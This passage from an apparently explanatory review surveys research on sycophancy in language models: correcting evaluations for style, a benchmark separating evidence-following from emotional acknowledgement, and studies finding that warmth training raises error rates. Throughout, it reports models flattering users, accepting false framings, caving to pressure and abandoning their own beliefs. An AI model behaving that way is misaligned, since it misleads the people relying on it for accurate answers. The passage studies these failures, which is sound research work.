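The model became more decisive and more consistent, but it was just as likely to side with the narrator and slightly worse at interpreting fables. An evaluation that measured only consistency would have shown an improvement.

The researchers trained only one size of model, and no person rated its new arguments. The figures for indirect advice and framing are also uncertain because the model scored its own replies. By its own scoring, 5.2% of the original model's replies accepted the user's framing, but a larger model acting as judge put the rate at 54.3%. The rate rose after training under both judges.

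### When style is the behaviour

The main objection to correcting for style is that some alignment failures consist largely of style. If a user shares an ordinary business plan, a model might call it "brilliant" before listing the same problems a blunter model would. Removing the praise before scoring would give the two responses the same score and hide the flattery. Adding "may" to an overconfident diagnosis would likewise hide the false confidence. The second step of the procedure is meant to prevent this, but it requires researchers to decide how much praise or confidence is appropriate.

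*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) separates two behaviours that sycophancy tests often combine. One score covers whether the model's judgments follow the evidence, and the other covers whether it acknowledges the user's feelings accurately and respects their choices. Suppose a manager is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and insists it was deliberate. A model can recognise the frustration and still say that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. Excessive praise counts against the first score, while ignoring the frustration counts against the second.

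One study tested eight models in 500 scenarios, with a simulated user who applied pressure over five messages. The models tended either to give in to the user or, when told to prioritise accuracy, to become cold. A single sycophancy score would count the shift to coldness as an improvement. Scoring coldness separately from giving in avoids this without the need to remove warmth from the responses.

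### Training a model to be warm

Someone can make a single response warmer without changing its facts, for example by adding a kind sentence. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a model can also be trained to be warm without affecting its accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's responses in 1,617 real conversations to make them warmer. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o had to add empathy, reassurance and informal language while preserving every fact and avoiding new formatting. The researchers then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses.

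The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the test. Training for warmth increased errors on all four tests.

| Test | Increase in error rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

In a regression that accounted for the model and the test, the average increase was 7.43 points. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the increase only to 6.99 points. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. Evaluations that use only neutral questions would therefore underestimate the problem.

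As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Depending on the model and the kind of question, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original model's to 13 points lower. This suggests that warmth caused the warm models' additional errors, but training on direct, concise answers may also have reduced errors in the cold models. The researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten messages by hand, and in some of the others, the instruction to validate users' feelings may have changed more than style.

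In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a control that the first study lacked. They trained three small models on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations, with either the original responses or warm rewrites. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three models on three tests that both studies used.

| Test | Original responses | Warm rewrites |
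|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Trivia | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Medical questions | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Training on the unchanged responses did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the difference between these conversations and the tests. If so, some of the errors in the first study may also have come from the conversations, although the results with cold rewrites are evidence against this. The studies are hard to reconcile because all three models in the second study had about 8 billion parameters, while the cold control used only larger ones. Training the larger models on the unchanged conversations would show how much of their loss came from warmth.

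The second study doesn't show that warmth is harmless. In another experiment, the researchers trained the same models on two versions of data closer to the tests, one warm throughout and one with its tone matched to the task. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, honesty fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three warm models. In the models trained on matched tone, it fell by 8, rose by 20 and fell by 6. GPT-4o wrote the two sets of training answers separately, so they may have differed in content as well as tone.

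The link between warmth and unsafe behaviour probably depends on the training method. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a method that made models safer even though their language became warmer. Its results on whether warmth and compliance have separate directions inside the models are exploratory.

Together, these studies suggest that style and substance are easier to separate in a text than in a model. Rewriting a finished answer can change its warmth without changing its claims, but training a model on warm answers can change the claims it makes later. A regression that controls for warmth could therefore over-correct by attributing a warm model's extra errors to its warmth and rating the model as accurate as a neutral one. An evaluation can correct for a judge's tendency to mistake warmth for accuracy, but it should still count every error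 a warm model makes.
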